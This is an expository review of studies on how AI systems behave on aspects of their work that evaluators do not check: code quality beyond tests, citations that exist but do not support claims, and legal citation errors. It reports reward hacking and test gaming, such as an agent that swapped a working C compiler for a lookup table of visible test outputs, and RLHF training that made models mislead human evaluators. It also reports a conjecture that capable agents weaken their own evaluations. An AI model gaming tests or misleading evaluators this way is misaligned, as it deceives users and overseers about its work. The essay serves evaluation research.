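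The warnings still did more good than harm. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, the sharing figure averaged about 21% over all the false headlines, well below 29.8%. But the set of false headlines was fixed in advance. Someone who could predict which false headlines the fact-checkers would skip could concentrate on those and get more shares than if there were no warnings.

The same problem could arise within a single AI answer. *SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method for highlighting uncertain claims in a model's output, and warns that users may assume the rest has been checked. The danger is greatest when a model repeats a false claim every time, because methods that look for disagreement between its answers then miss it.

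### Do people relax after seeing evidence of a check?

Citations can increase trust even if nobody has checked them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some answers had no citations, while others had one or five, either relevant or picked at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, although random ones earned less trust than relevant ones, and five did no better than one. Participants hovered over a citation to see its address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. When they did this and the citations were random, average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. (People who looked may have been more suspicious to begin with.)

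*Search Arena* (2025), which analyses people's choices between answers from models that search the web, found that people preferred irrelevant citations almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). In *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that supported the text. How easy it is to fake support therefore seems to vary with the audience and the subject.

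The kind of evidence shown to the checker also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge details a model had supposedly extracted from articles, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a model's explanation of why the answer was right. People with the paragraphs judged about as well as those with the full article, and faster. Those with the explanations were also fast, but they accepted more answers and detected fewer errors. A model can fake an explanation that argues for an answer, but not a paragraph from the source.

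None of these studies compares evaluators who know that a check has passed with evaluators who don't. The nearest comparison is a factory task in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), in which 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot found every defect in the first three rounds, then missed 5 of 24 defects in the last. Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of those 5, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and took their time, so the students with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them.

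The robot was probably still worth having. If the students working alone found the other defects at the same rate, they would have caught about 20 of the 24 in the last round, compared with about 22 for the robot and student together. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, also found that a second check helped overall when both inspectors were human. Pairs found more targets than people working alone in two experiments. In one, second inspectors saw the first inspector's marks and spent less time searching than the first inspectors had. In the other, the marks were hidden, and Cymek found no sign of reduced effort. Evaluators can therefore avoid some of the loss in effort by not showing one check's results to whoever does the next.

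### What code reviewers do when the tests pass

Many software projects use continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each proposed change before a person reviews it. In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated a study of how reviewers discuss test code, *When testing meets code review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018). After projects adopted GitHub's automation service, reviewers talked less about improving the tests and finding defects. They may have trusted the automation too much, or it may have already caught the problems they used to raise.

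Other evidence suggests the opposite. Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, found that reviewers were more likely to add comments after a successful build, perhaps because they wait for the tests before spending time on a change. Some developers quoted in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) said that automation frees them to concentrate on logic, security and design. If they are right, checking one aspect of a change makes the others harder to fake.

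Reviewers may also be more careful when they know that AI wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. For AI-written changes, they relied less on test coverage as sufficient evidence, and 55.2% considered their own reasoning through critical cases sufficient, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. These are self-reports, and the users who rarely opened a citation might also describe themselves as careful.

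An added check can shift reviewers' attention even if it doesn't change how much they trust the work. *Test-Driven Code Review* describes an experiment in which 93 developers carried out more than 150 reviews. Those who read the tests before the main code found more defects in the tests and the same proportion of defects in the main code, but fewer maintainability problems in the main code. These reviewers would have been less likely to notice if a system had written messy code.

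*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model judge's verdict on one criterion can depend on the others it is judging at the same time. Human graders have a related weakness, the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects the scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared model judges with two human raters on each of two sets of essays. The median halo score for the models was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second, while the humans' halo scores were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Replacing people with models may therefore reduce the halo effect, though models show it too.

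The evidence shows that people sometimes examine work less closely after an earlier check. Where researchers measured the overall result, the check still helped. However, the fakes in these experiments did not adapt to the checks, whereas a system in training could.

### Do more tools leave more unchecked?

So far the number of aspects has stayed fixed. Wang and Huang argue in their Proposition 2 that an AI agent's aspects multiply as it gets more tools. Each of T tools adds at least one aspect, namely whether the agent uses it properly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent passes the output of one correctly to the next. If a fixed fraction α of pairs interact, the number of aspects is at least

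N = T + α·T(T − 1)/2

Each check costs at least some fixed amount, so a budget that grows more slowly than T² covers a share of the aspects that shrinks towards zero. With α = 0.4 and two checks per tool, an agent with 10 tools has 28 aspects and 20 checks, enough to cover 71%. An agent with 100 tools has 2,080 aspects and 200 checks, enough to cover about 10%. Wang and Huang consider this decline in coverage normal, because connecting another tool costs about the same each time, while testing it against all the existing tools costs more each time.

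This arithmetic is correct, but the proposition also includes the claim that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed share of its aspects unchecked. That claim depends on lower coverage always meaning more distortion, which the three-aspect example in the previous section contradicts.

The assumption about α is also open to doubt. Wang and Huang rule out α = 0 because tools that never interact would offer no advantage over single tools. But each tool could interact with only a limited number of others. If that number is four, T tools have 2T interacting pairs and 3T aspects in all, so two checks per tool cover two-thirds of the aspects, however many tools the agent has. The interactions may also differ greatly in importance. If the 200 checks cover the aspects that account for 90% of the value, the remaining 1,880 aspects account for only 10%.

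In the earn-or-fake model, a large number of aspects is a concern for a different reason. The lowest threshold depends on the easiest unchecked fake, not on the share of aspects the evaluator checks. If the thresholds of unchecked aspects are spread at random between 2 and 12, the lowest of 8 will average about 3.1 and the lowest of 1,880 about 2.0. Even if the evaluator still checked 71% of aspects for the agent with 100 tools, roughly 590 would remain unchecked, and their lowest threshold would also average about 2.0. Whether that matters depends on how much damage the easy fakes can do.

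Wang and Huang suggest testing their proposition by giving the same model more tools and measuring quality on aspects that nobody evaluates. A fair test would also need to show that any decline came from the evaluation, because a larger set of tools might be harder for the model to use.

### Can one test cover many aspects?

Evaluators can check the final outcome instead of each interaction between tools. Suppose an agent uses a calendar, a search tool and a payment tool to book a flight. Evaluators can look in the airline's records to see whether the right person has a seat on the right day and whether the airline charged the card once. A mistake in passing information between tools would probably show up there. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) recommends this kind of test for AI-written code because an agent can trivially pass tests it wrote itself. The test compares outcomes with real-world facts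 that the code's author can't fake.

Wang and Huang argue against such tests using their point, described earlier, that a single score has only one dimension. They say the agent can then improve only in the direction that raises the score fastest, and that every direction at right angles to it is uncontrolled. With N aspects, the controlled fraction is 1/N.

The reply is mistaken because what a score contains differs from what it depends on. A single number can control many aspects because the direction that raises the score fastest can change as the agent moves. For example, a score equal to minus the squared distance from a target in 100 dimensions is highest only when all 100 coordinates are right. Likewise, if the flight test fails whenever any of 20 steps goes wrong, the agent gains nothing by faking one of them, even though the result is only a pass or a fail.

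A single result doesn't show which step went wrong, which makes training harder. If each of the 20 steps succeeds 80% of the time independently, the agent passes only about 1% of the time and gets little to learn from. The flight test also misses anything that leaves the booking unchanged, such as whether the agent read private emails along the way. End-to-end tests therefore handle a growing number of interactions well when those interactions affect the result, but they don't help with a growing number of aspects that the result doesn't reveal.

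### Could a capable system weaken the checks themselves?

Wang and Huang also consider agents that make the evaluation less effective, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. They assume that effective coverage never rises as the agent becomes more capable, because more capable agents produce more complex outputs. Two findings give this some support. Rahman and colleagues report an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which greater complexity made 385 developers more likely to accept incorrect code. Irons and colleagues found preliminary evidence that people rely more on wrong answers when the answers are complex. But a more capable agent could also write simpler code for the same task, and evaluators can use more capable models too.

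Wang and Huang use this assumption, and also assume that agents can deliberately spend resources on weakening the evaluation, to conjecture that there is a critical level of capability. An agent below that level puts everything into its work, but above it the agent spends something on weakening the evaluation, because extra work brings diminishing returns. They state that they have not proved this. Their argument shows at best that the returns on work and on weakening the evaluation cross at some level of capability. A proof would also have to show that they don't cross back at a higher level.

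The report example shows why that step matters. Suppose the evaluator checks that the source exists, and the system can spend 1 unit to write so obscurely that faking support and faking the argument each take half as many units. Obscure writing is then worthwhile from k = 2, whereas before the system had no reason to fake anything until k = 3. Above k = 21 it is no longer worthwhile, because faking takes so few units that halving them saves less than 1. If obscure writing also took proportionally fewer units as capability rose, there would be no upper limit.

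Wang and Huang's second conjecture is that just above the critical level, a more capable agent may leave its users worse off. In the earn-or-fake model, this can happen even if the agent never tampers with the evaluation. When the source is checked and there is no obscure writing, a system at k = 2.9 makes sure the source supports its claim, but one at k = 3.1 does not.

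## Is code that passes its tests good in other respects?

Whether a system neglects, fakes or improves the unchecked aspects of its work depends on how much effort each takes, which nobody has measured directly. But there is plenty of evidence of what systems do when they write code, because code is usually checked with automatic tests and researchers can measure several qualities that the tests don't cover, such as how easy the program is to extend.

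### What maintainers turn down

METR's study with software maintainers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code, then submits a change without seeing the tests that will grade it. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. Five models wrote these changes, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes for comparison, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

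Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average across the models, the test score was 24 points higher than the maintainers' score, down from 35 before the adjustment. The adjustment may be too small, because the human changes had already been through review once, and maintainers might accept fewer than 68% of people's first drafts.

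Some changes were refused because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem, not because of poor quality, so the gap partly reflects errors that the tests missed. The mix of reasons also changed from model to model. Acceptance hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality.

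METR lists several weaknesses in its design. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic tools, knew that the changes had passed a test-based grader, and might have recognised the human changes. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems, so neglect is a more likely explanation than difficulty. Displacement cannot be ruled out either, because there was no differently trained version of the same models to compare.

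Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the problem description didn't mention. METR assumes that maintainers would refuse every change that fails the tests, and it found only one exception among 27 problems. If exceptions are more common, the 24-point gap is overstated, but the finding about changes that passed is unaffected.

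### Features that work only one at a time

Tests often check a program's features separately, but users combine them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents received a full written specification and could run visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features in ways the specification required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query.

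Almost all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the search for a solution was organised. The gap also grew with program size. Its 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by 27 or 28 points (Zhao and colleagues give both figures) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length predicts the gap only loosely, with an R² of 0.21.

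Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong. If a program handles each of three features correctly 90% of the time, independently, it will handle all three together only 73% of the time, a gap of 17 points without any gaming. Weaker models also had larger gaps than stronger ones, whereas the earn-or-fake model predicts the opposite if faking gets easier with capability. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but shared too little information to work together.

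Exploits were rare but could be extreme. One agent, assigned to write a C compiler, instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. This scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it kept the table. This is the closest case to displacement in SpecBench, because selecting on the visible score replaced a partly working program with a useless one.

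Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests neglect, because the agent could do the work once the visible tests covered it. On several other tasks the gap barely moved, which suggests difficulty. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to conflicting demands on tightly connected code. But a gap can also grow because the visible score rises, so the increase is weak evidence of displacement.

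A different C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, is a clearer case of neglect. Its developers tested it on a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs and continued until it passed them all. It scored 83.3% on SpecBench's hidden tests. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features, but it accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that declares the same variable twice. The developers' suite had no tests for whether the compiler rejected invalid programs. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation, because a model that can write the rest of a compiler can presumably write a check for repeated declarations.

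### Structure that tests don't reach

A program that gives the right output in every case can still be badly organised. For *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a change to make, hidden tests of the output and a hidden check of the structure. They ran 23 configurations, in which models either answered directly or worked as agents.

In one project, the task is to make a function that adds two numbers work for more and more types of number. A model can write a separate copy for each type, or one generic definition that covers them all. Both pass every test, but the structural check accepts only the generic version, because the copies need another edit whenever somebody adds a type. According to the paper's text, 17 of the 23 configurations wrote copies that passed the tests and failed the check, but its results table gives 13.

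The overall figures don't match either. According to the text, 64 of the 483 attempts passed the tests but failed the structural check, while the figures in the table add up to 32. Another 175 attempts passed both. Depending on which count is right, 15% or 27% of the changes that passed the tests had a structure that Zhu and colleagues consider poor.

A generic addition function takes only a few lines, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the copies. Neglect is a more likely explanation, although the task never asked for a generic version, and a programmer who needed only four types might also write copies. On five other projects, none of the configurations passed both checks. Those projects required changes that the models may have been unable to make, such as reusing an existing part of the project or keeping two parts independent.

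### Erosion as programs grow

In SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues had agents repeatedly extend their own code, a setting where poor structure might matter more than in a program that nobody changes. Their main measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's total "mass" in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, and a function's mass is its complexity multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. If a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 3 and 16 lines each, the large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 12 each, so erosion is 200/320, or about 63%.

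Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models on 36 problems with 196 stages in total. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and the average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options. Redundant code also became more common in about three-quarters of runs.

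Much of this code was also incorrect. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of stages, though it passed the tests of core behaviour at 66.8%. The erosion therefore can't be explained by agents doing well on tests by sacrificing structure. The agents never saw the tests, so any influence of testing must have come from their earlier training.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-run Python projects. Their average erosion was 0.34, half the agents' 0.68, and erosion rose over time in 53% of them. The agents' erosion grew about five times as fast per step, but the steps are hard to compare because a new feature can transform a small program, while a typical edit to a large, established project changes its average very little.

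Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether three models would write better code when given a prompt that listed habits to avoid, such as needless complexity. GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, and GPT 5.4's from 0.51 to 0.28. The models could therefore have avoided much of the original erosion, but by default they didn't. In most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage at about the same rate, perhaps because preventing this is difficult. The prompt also reduced the share of stages at which all tests passed by an average of 2.4 percentage points across the three models. There may therefore be some trade-off between structure and correctness, although each model had passed all tests at only a few dozen stages without the prompt.

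### Whether faster code is faster

A test that compares outputs can't detect a failed attempt to make a program faster, because the slow version gives the right output too. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 changes in which coding agents tried to fix a performance problem in a public project. The agents changed tests in 37% of them, but only 11% included a test or benchmark of performance.

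One agent reported cutting a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. It added a test requiring the calculation to finish within 2 seconds, and a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second. With either limit, the test would catch a return to the original speed, but it would still pass if the calculation took ten times as long as the agent reported. Before the project accepted the change, nobody in the discussion mentioned repeating the measurement.

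Qi and colleagues then ran 30 accepted changes that had each altered a test. Eighteen delivered the speed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. They report that nobody could have used the accompanying tests to tell a real improvement from a missing one. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs the tests didn't cover. The pursuit of speed may have come at the expense of correctness in some of these, but finding out would require comparable changes made without that goal. The missing speed gains could be due to difficulty, since performance is hard to predict without measuring it, or to neglect, since few agents had to pass a performance test.

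### Is agents' code worse than people's?

A shortfall in AI-written code means less if human code has it too. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, compared the two by having agents build on each. They took problems from SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, removed the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the new version only if it passed the existing tests without already solving the benchmark problem. An agent then tried to solve that problem, once starting from the agent's version and once from the original human code.

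Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse starting from agent-written code than from human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by as much as 13.1 percentage points. They did better in three of the other comparisons and equally well in one. The largest improvement, 6.2 points, was a single extra success on a set of only 16 problems. When an agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points, it was the human-written code in 64% of cases.

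This design is stronger than a comparison of scores because it holds the second task constant and changes only who wrote the earlier code. However, memorization could explain part of the drop. OpenAI's audit found that the leading models it examined could recall some of SWE-bench Verified's human-written solutions from training. A recalled solution fits the human code exactly but may not fit an agent's rewrite, even if the rewrite is just as good.

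Patel and colleagues also looked for features that predicted which starting point would work better. Differences in cyclomatic complexity between the two versions did not predict this, and neither did the other standard measures of the starting code. A useful predictor was whether the agent had changed how a function handled bad input or errors, for example by returning a default value where the human code would have stopped with an error. The odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high when the agent had made such a change. These results weaken the case for using erosion scores to measure how hard code is to extend, at least over a single further change.

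Agents do better in studies of real projects. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 37,623 proposed changes from five commercial agents and from people. Within 90 days, projects had reverted 11.5% of the accepted human changes, compared with 6.1% of OpenAI Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The other three agents' rates did not differ significantly from the human rate. Patterns that suggest a security weakness, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of agents' changes and 4.6% of people's, but in 9.5% of Claude Code's. The agents thus differed more from one another than they did, as a group, from people.

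Users choose which agent gets which job, so these differences may reflect the tasks as much as the code. Claude Code's changes, for instance, were far larger than those of the other agents. Kraishan also detected reverts by searching the messages on later edits of one file for signs of a revert, so the count could include reversals of something else. The figures cover changes that projects had already accepted, so reviewers may have filtered out the worst ones.

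Even with the same data, the answer can depend on the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked whether people or agents later modified 854,139 lines of code, and analysed the results in 88 ways. A single edit can alter a thousand lines, so treating each line as independent makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Devin's code was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 cross-project analyses that treated lines as independent, but in only 3 of 22 when the analyses allowed for lines in the same project changing together. Comparisons within the same project showed no difference.

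The analyses generally suggested that code from agents under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasts longer than human code. Developers may leave code alone because it works well or because they are afraid to touch it, so code that lasts longer isn't necessarily better. Neither this study nor Kraishan's can isolate the effects of difficulty, neglect or displacement, because both compare authors whose training and tasks differ in many ways at once.

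### Does training on tests cause the shortfall?

None of the results so far compares a model trained on tests with the same model trained without them, the comparison that would reveal displacement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) gave an early sign that training could matter. After training for human approval, a model's programs were no more likely to be correct, but people who had only a few minutes to judge them accepted more of the wrong ones. This rise in approval without a rise in correctness is the pattern of neglect. Some of the wrong programs passed all the tests that the evaluators had written to check correctness.

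Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a more controlled experiment on automatic tests and fixed the main analysis in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short programming problems, with two groups of five runs, each 400 training steps long. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Everything else was the same. Zhang then scored both groups on 292 new problems, using the larger kind of test set.

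The weak tests rewarded wrong programs. Models trained on them received 8.4 percentage points more reward than those trained on the strong tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger test set and judged that 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the larger test set or because of time limits. Yet on the new problems, the models trained on strong tests were only 0.2 points ahead, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. Both groups did better than the untrained model. Two other small models gave similar results.

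The wrong programs seem to repeat mistakes the models already made before training. Their share of the rewarded programs stayed roughly constant during training. For 9 of the 11 most persistent kinds of error, the untrained models' accepted programs contained the same mistake at least as often as the trained models' did. The training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain this. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so training favours the wrong program only when no correct attempt at the same problem passes. That was the case in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing attempt.

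Training on the weak tests sacrificed little, if any, correctness on the inputs they omit. It also neglected little that more tests could have corrected, since using roughly thirty times as many brought almost no benefit. The models were probably limited by how much they could learn in 400 steps. Neither reward measured the code's structure, so the experiment doesn't address whether training on tests makes code harder to maintain.

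Some evidence suggests the effect could be larger elsewhere. On 47 of the new problems, the weak tests had accepted at least one program from the untrained Qwen model that failed the larger test set. On those problems, the model did 1.6 points better after training on the strong tests than after training on the weak ones. Zhang made this comparison only after seeing the data, and the difference did not clearly recur in the other two models. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who deliberately made a verifier accept certain wrong answers every time. Depending on the pattern of errors, performance during training either levelled off below its best or collapsed.

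## Do real citations support the claims they are attached to?

A program can check whether a citation's link opens, and a reader can quickly see whether the page is on topic, but checking whether it supports the claim is slow. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) used 83 lines of code to test whether links open. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), graduate students took about ten minutes to judge each sentence from an AI research system against the material behind it.

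Deep research agents search the web many times and then write a long report with citations. Google's agent gave an average of 113 links per question in Rao and colleagues' data. At ten minutes a link, a person would need about 19 hours to check one report.

### How often the support is missing

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models answer research questions from a set of 130, then extracted each claim with its cited link. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% of the pages were on topic. The pages supported a much smaller share of the claims, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had one of the widest gaps. Nearly all its links opened and 94% led to a page on the topic, but the pages supported only 48% of its claims.

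Several features of the method lower the support figures. The judge was a model, and the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts beforehand. It failed a claim if the cited page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the support judge received the same extract, it would have missed any evidence further down. The software also assigned a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a link meant only for the last sentence could be marked as not supporting the earlier ones.

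Jeong used a less strict scale with three grades. Three open-weight models answered unsolved biomedical questions with the help of research databases and produced 4,863 citations, of which only 0.7% had an invented identifier. A judge then compared 4,649 real citations with the claims they accompanied. The paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. The success rate is 37% if partial support counts as failure, just below Onweller and colleagues' range, and 84% if it counts as success, above that range. Much of the disagreement between studies of this kind could therefore come from how they treat a source that supports only part of a claim.

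The figure for wrong papers is also uncertain. It was 10.6% when a second model judged the same material. Both judges read only the title and abstract, but reading the full text made little difference in a sample of 149 citations, where the rate was 16.1%. People without medical expertise checked a small number of citations and flagged fewer. The rate also depends heavily on which model supplied the citations, from 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4 to 20.2% for Qwen3.6 and 56.7% for GLM-5.1, although GLM-5.1 supplied only 97.

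Human authors misquote their sources too, and neither study had its judges grade human-written papers. The results therefore show that many citations do not support the claims they are attached to, but not that models cite less accurately than people.

Models that produce better links also seem to cite sources that better support their claims. GLM-5.1 invented the most identifiers in Jeong's study and also cited the wrong paper most often, while DeepSeek-V4 did best on both. In Onweller and colleagues' results, the two models with the most broken links had the lowest support. This is weak evidence against the idea that producing real links comes at the expense of support, because a more capable model may be better at everything.

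### Why the right topic is easier than the right evidence

Search tools are built to find pages on the right topic. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that these tools often rank texts by similarity to the query. A search for evidence that a treatment reduces a symptom will bring up papers that mention both, whether they found a benefit, no effect or harm. The model still has to determine which of these results each paper reports.

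A chatbot also has to keep track of where each fact came from. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots and found that some claims rested on pages the chatbot had found but not cited. In those cases the chatbot had the evidence but cited the wrong page, as in the vaccine answer that cited an eye study.

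Searching more seems to make both jobs harder. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches, for two models. The table gives four of the seven limits.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page on topic | GPT-5.4: claim supported | Claude Opus 4.6: page on topic | Claude Opus 4.6: claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 79% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 99% | 46% | 92% | 74% |
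| 50 | 97% | 38% | 98% | 61% |
| 150 | 99% | 17% | 100% | 58% |

The easier checks showed almost no change while the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported their claims fell by 62 points. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, which is a form of difficulty. The software's treatment of uncited sentences might also account for some of the fall, if more searching led to longer passages between links. The paper doesn't report how many citations each percentage is based on, so the exact size of the drop may not mean much. The fall cannot be displacement, because no check changed between settings.

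Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source research systems in which an orchestrator agent assembles a report from notes that other agents take as they search. Among statements that needed a citation, the share with a supporting one (citation recall) was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit often attached an invented, precise-looking statistic to a real source that didn't contain it, yet its reports scored about as high as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality.

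Most of the errors arose when an agent combined several documents. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the excerpts taken from single documents had a mistake, compared with 70.8% of sentences in the notes that merged them. (Mistakes here include missing citations as well as false statements.) This again suggests that the task is hard, but some neglect is likely too. When Hirsch and colleagues added a line to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information, recall on 50 questions rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, with no loss of quality. Giving the orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the notes helped about as much. The standard errors are between three and four points, so either gain could be partly due to chance, but if the first is real, the system was already able to cite more carefully than it did.

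### Links and references that don't exist

It is easier to check that a cited page exists than that it supports the claim, yet AI systems still cite pages that don't exist. Rao and colleagues counted a link as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of links were invented, depending on the model. The rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents together and 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. They call these figures lower bounds, but a real page would also count as invented if its link didn't open and the archive had never saved it, which pushes the figures up.

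Models without search fabricate far more references, because they have to recall them from training. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. The database tools in Jeong's study may explain why fabricated references were so rare there.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examines whether training rewards cause models to invent citations. The study put 900 questions to 12 versions of open-weight models. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and the others had further training. Asking for at least two citations raised the proportion of answers with a false citation from 34% to 74% in the further-trained models. In the base models, the proportion fell from 9% to 1%, largely because they seldom cite anything. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller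 effect, so length alone doesn't explain the rise.

This looks like a system that has learned to make answers seem well sourced. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number, but not on whether they were real. It ranked the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations, which a careless evaluator might well reward too.

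But the timing of the increase doesn't fit reward hacking well. False citations rose steeply in the first stage of further training, when a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no reward. The later stages, which do use preferences or rewards, added comparatively little. The models may have learned from the examples to follow instructions even when they have no source to give. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproved, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

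Rao and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of adding an existence check. They gave three models their link checker and had them answer 435 questions, correcting their citations as they went. The share of links that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

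When a link check finds a dead link, a model can look for the page it actually used, drop the citation, or attach any working page on the same topic. The last option would pass the check without adding support for the claim. The research was designed to measure whether sources exist, so its results can't distinguish between these responses. GPT-5.1 gave 11 links per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the main study, which suggests that it dropped many citations, although the questions and set-up were not identical.

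### Have false descriptions replaced invented cases in court?

Court filings offer a longer record. In 2023, judges began to punish lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, which gave lawyers a strong reason to check that the cases they cite exist. If those checks shifted the errors to what lawyers don't check, false descriptions of real cases should have become more common relative to invented cases.

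In a February 2026 opinion quoted in Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote that citation errors now often take the form of "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases". These are harder to catch than invented cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) sorts legal citation errors into five kinds: a case that doesn't exist, a name and reference that belong to two different cases, a wrong page number, a false quotation, and a misstatement of what the case says. A database search can reveal the first two, but someone has to open the opinion to find the others.

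The lawyer Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions that deal with such errors. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, lists ten invented cases, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation, so misdescription is not a new problem. Of the 50 decisions listed for 19 to 29 May 2026, 42 involved something invented, 28 a misrepresented authority and 14 a false quotation. Only six involved misrepresentation or false quotation without anything invented. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) also found that invented citations were the most common type of error up to December 2025.

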